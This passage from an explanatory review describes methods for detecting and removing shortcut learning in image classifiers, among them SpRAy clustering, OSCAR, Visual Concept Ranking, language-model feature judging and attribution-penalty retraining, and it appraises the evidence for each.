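3. It links each map to the maps most similar to it, then looks for groups with many links inside them and few links between them.
4. It measures how separate the groups are. The calculation produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues. If the maps fell into four completely separate groups, exactly four of these would be zero. In real data, a few values near zero followed by a jump suggest distinct groups.
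5. A person looks at the groups and works out what the maps in each have in common.

The older classifier's maps for the horse photographs fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of riding competitions. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it put photographs with similar scenes and colours together.

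The researchers already knew about the tag, but SpRAy also led them to an artefact they had missed when they earlier looked through heat maps for all 20 kinds of object. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so they had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the pictures were filled out strongly affected the network's output.

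SpRAy doesn't need classification errors or a list of suspected artefacts, but a person still has to recognise what a group shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues could do this without special training because the pictures showed horses and aeroplanes. They also had to edit pictures to confirm that the classifiers depended on the tag and the strips.

The grouping may need more human help than these examples suggest. In an April 2026 study, Delzer and Bender tried to use SpRAy to label which images contained a known spurious feature, in nine versions of five small datasets. In four versions, the labels were too inaccurate to use. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the maps. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the feature could have gotten the same results.

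SpRAy worked best on artificial pictures in which background brightness was the spurious feature. It did not find the intended groups in photographs of faces, where a model could use a person's sex to guess whether they were blond. It often grouped the photographs by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender were looking for a colour difference between tissue images from two hospitals, but SpRAy picked out some images with a black bar across them. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so SpRAy may have found another real shortcut. The researchers had no labels for the bar and did not investigate it.

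### Comparing models region by region

A person may be unable to interpret a group of heat maps if the feature is invisible or spread across the whole image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases, OSCAR. It tests whether a model relies on the same parts of an image as another model trained to recognise a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex.

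OSCAR compares three models. The audited model is the one under suspicion. The reference model does the same task but is trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women. The attribute model predicts sex. OSCAR divides each test image into regions, averages each model's attributions within each region, and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images to produce one overall ranking per model.

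The audited model and the attribute model might both rank the lungs highly just because most of the detail in a chest X-ray is there. OSCAR therefore uses the reference model's ranking to predict each of the other two rankings, and correlates the differences between the actual and predicted rankings. For example, suppose a region is predicted to come 40th for the audited model but comes 10th. If it also ranks higher than predicted for the attribute model, this raises the correlation.

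Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models they had trained on data that strongly encouraged a shortcut. One model learned to detect fluid around the lungs from 4,975 X-rays of women with fluid and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of men with fluid and 25 of women without it. Other models identified blond hair in photographs or Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. When the researchers added more of the rare combinations to the training data, the models did better on their worst group and the correlations fell, towards zero for the X-rays.

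OSCAR also distinguished information a model contains from information it uses. A simple classifier could recover patients' sex from the internal activity of both the most skewed X-ray model (AUC 0.92) and the balanced one (AUC 0.91). The balanced model therefore still represented sex, although it did much better on its worst group and OSCAR found much less sign of a shortcut in it.

This could help with cues that nobody can see, such as those that reveal a patient's race in medical scans. But someone has to suspect the attribute, have it recorded for each patient, and collect enough exceptions to train the reference model. OSCAR would not reveal that a model relies on a hospital's marker if nobody had recorded which images had one.

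A single ranking for a whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) therefore compares the three models' rankings separately for each image. It maps the regions that contribute to the audited model's agreement with the attribute model, called shortcut contributions, and those that contribute to its agreement with the reference model, called task contributions. It then groups images whose pairs of maps are similar.

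Automated searches found several distinct patterns within single datasets, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and pictures of skin lesions. The groups had different error rates, so an inspector could start with those with the highest.

To test the maps, the researchers altered regions and ran the models again. Hiding or weakening the task regions made the models substantially less accurate, which is good evidence that the models needed those regions. Weakening the shortcut regions while strengthening the task regions generally narrowed the performance gaps between groups of people. Because this test changed both kinds of region at once, the improvement does not show how accurate the shortcut maps were on their own.

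The shortcut maps are also easy to misread. A region contributes to agreement if it ranks higher than expected for both models or lower than expected for both, so a bright region may be one that the audited model largely ignores.

### Testing thousands of words

Visual Concept Ranking searches for shortcuts without anyone having to name a suspected attribute. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* for models that take pictures and text as input and answer in words. It resembles the concept scores described in the first section, but those required a person to supply example pictures for each concept. Visual Concept Ranking can test the 20,000 most common English words and a list of medical terms on a set of unlabelled pictures.

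1. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each word fits each picture.
2. For each word, a regression finds the direction in the tested model's internal activity that best predicts these scores.
3. The researchers calculate how a small step in that direction would change the probability of a given answer, such as "malignant", and average the result over all the pictures.
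4. They repeat the process on random resamples of the pictures and keep the words whose effect is consistently different from zero. At the usual 5% threshold, 20,000 words with no effect would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so they divide the threshold by the number of words.

Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on artificial pictures of shapes. They trained models on pictures in which features such as colour correlated with the answer to different degrees, then measured how much changing each feature affected the models' answers. The method's scores matched these measurements fairly well for six of the eight pairs of features, with correlations above 0.6. It failed on the other two pairs, which concerned position (top or bottom, and left or right). Heat maps are better for position, so the two methods could complement each other.

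They also tested what happens when the pictures used to inspect a model differ from its training data. For example, a hospital might inspect a pneumonia model using its own X-rays, on which a marker usually accompanies pneumonia. Even if the model used only the lungs, its positive answers would tend to coincide with the marker, so a method that only compares features with answers would wrongly report a shortcut. In 60 trials with a similar mismatch, Visual Concept Ranking was right 92% of the time about whether a feature made an answer more or less likely, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation alone.

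The researchers then applied the method to skin lesions. Earlier work had found that adding worked examples to a commercial model's instructions improved its results for patients with darker skin but worsened them for patients with lighter skin. The researchers looked for the visual features behind this kind of change and tested the method's suggestions by editing pictures. They had to study an open model that behaved similarly, because the method requires access to a model's internal activity. A hospital that can only send pictures to a company's model could not use the method.

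The search could also miss an artefact that no word on the list describes, or one that the picture-matching model does not recognise. When the search finds an influential word, someone still has to decide whether the model being tested should use the feature that word describes.

### A language model as the judge

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave this decision to a language model in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In work from November 2026, they used the chest-drain problem from the fifth section, in which a classifier detects the treatment for a collapsed lung instead of the collapse.

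The researchers added a simple final layer to an existing X-ray network and trained that layer as a classifier on 1,152 X-rays. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither, so the presence of a drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. The researchers trained another network to break down the X-ray network's internal activity into 12,288 features, then kept the 120 that best separated the two kinds of X-ray.

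Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that can interpret images, described what each of these features highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. In one version, a high score meant the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, it meant the feature was a spurious cue rather than evidence of a collapsed lung. The researchers kept features that scored at least 8, which left 24 in the first version and 38 in the second.

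With the broader instructions, the language model flagged drains, as well as heart-monitor wires, text printed on the X-rays and black strips at the edges. These are plausible artefacts, and a search for tubes alone would probably have missed the text and the strips. However, the instructions mentioned medical equipment, which gave the language model a hint about drains.

Fel and colleagues used the selected features to score another 600 X-rays by how likely they were to contain a spurious cue. They compared high-scoring and low-scoring X-rays to work out which directions in the network's internal activity represented the cues. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions.

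They checked the result against drain labels produced by an automatic detector. The directions found with the language model's help captured nearly all of the direction calculated from the labels, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete. They also measured accuracy on 100 test patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung (present or absent) and drain (present or absent). Before the correction, the classifier was right for 33.3% of patients in its worst group. Training it on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and some versions that used the language model's selections matched or exceeded that.

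These results suggest that a language model can recognise a familiar artefact, but they are weak evidence that it can replace an expert. With 25 patients in each group, one patient changes the score by four percentage points, and 56.0% is not much better than guessing. The researchers also used the drain labels to choose the best settings and to balance the 600 X-rays, but someone looking for an unknown artefact would have no such labels. The comparison used these labels rather than radiologists' opinions of the 120 features, so it provides little evidence about the language model's judgements of wires or printed text.

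The choice of problem also made the test easier. Researchers have discussed chest drains as a shortcut since at least 2018, so the language model's training data may have included those discussions. A harder test would use an artefact that nobody had written about.

### Retraining a model to ignore a feature

When an expert has identified a spurious feature, she can mark where it appears in each image, and developers can retrain the model to ignore those areas. Ross and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2017, and Rieger and colleagues a similar one in 2020. As Delzer and Bender explain, such methods penalise large attributions in areas that the expert considers irrelevant. In a simple version, training minimises

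prediction error + λ Σ *mᵢaᵢ*².

Here *aᵢ* is the attribution for pixel *i*, *mᵢ* is 1 if the expert marked that pixel and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the marker is a single pixel, and the marker model has a prediction error of 0.30 and an attribution of 0.5 on that pixel. Another model uses the lungs and has an error of 0.33 and no attribution on the marker. Ordinary training would favour the marker model. With λ set to 1, the marker model's total rises to 0.55 while the lung model's stays at 0.33, so training favours the lung model.

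Like a heat map, this method works only for features that occupy a distinct area of the image. The model may also start to rely on another artefact that the expert did not mark.

A clean heat map after retraining does not show that the repair worked, because the retraining directly pushed down attributions to the marker, and attributions can be wrong. Developers should add the marker to some images and remove it from others, then check whether the model's answers change. They should also measure accuracy separately for each combination of diagnosis and marker. The marker model is always right in two of these four groups and always wrong in the other two, so its accuracy averaged across the groups is 50%, compared with 90% across all images.

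Delzer and Bender used this average to compare five repair methods on the nine dataset versions mentioned above. In eight versions, they had made the spurious feature very strong. Each of these had 800 training images, only eight of them from the rarest group. The ninth contained 1,507 real images of ovarian follicles. Mature follicles were usually larger in these images, but size is not a valid sign of maturity. The last column of the table averages the results over all nine versions.

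| Method | What it does | What it requires | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | | 64.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels for some images | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly | Group labels for all images | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction in the model's internal activity that represents the feature | Labels for the feature on some images | 75.2% |
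| RR-ClArC | Penalises the model for being sensitive to that direction | Labels for the feature on some images | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds altered images that expose the shortcut | A verdict on each altered image | 84.1% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was best on six of the nine versions and second best on two. It alters each image until the model changes its answer, and a teacher then says whether the altered image shows the new class. If the model switches from "healthy" to "cancer" when only the colour of the tissue has changed, the teacher rejects the new answer. The method then adds the altered image to the training data with the label "healthy", which teaches the model that colour does not matter. Bender and colleagues had earlier found that this can work even when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious pattern.

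The teacher was another model, trained on balanced data that real developers would not have. A human expert would have needed to judge four altered versions of each image, or about 4,000 pictures for a set of 1,000, and would sometimes make mistakes. Bender was also first author on the paper that introduced this method, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

The method brought no improvement on one version of the tissue images. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because they lacked the expertise to tell whether the altered tissue looked realistic or which class it belonged to.

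The other four methods need labels, and using SpRAy to supply them usually made the repair less effective. With correct labels, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8%. With SpRAy's labels, it lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

It was also hard to choose the best repaired model. In the eight constructed versions, the images set aside for this choice included only two from the rarest group, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a poor model could be chosen by luck. Anyone repairing the marker model would therefore need to check the result on a good number of ill patients without a marker, even if the repair method didn't need them for training.

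### Searching and judging

Automated searches greatly reduce how much a person has to examine. Nobody could look through 12,288 internal features or test 20,000 words by hand. But a search can only identify what a model relies on, so someone must still judge whether that feature will still be reliable when the model is in use.

As with the asthma rule, whether a clue is an artefact depends on the model's purpose. SpRAy grouped photographs with hurdles separately, just as it did those with copyright tags. Hurdles would be a reasonable clue for sorting pictures from riding competitions, but a poor one for finding horses in fields. In Fel and colleagues' study, the researchers had already made this judgement by defining what counted as evidence in their instructions to the language model.

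Some cases also need more expertise than others. Anyone can see that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, and a language model can probably be trusted with many cases this simple. The clotting-time curves in Münster were harder to interpret, because the inspectors had to know about a change in the hospital's measurements. A language model with access to the hospital's equipment logs might make the same connection, and could check far more features than the inspectors. If nobody had recorded the change, the hospital would still have to ask staff who remembered it.
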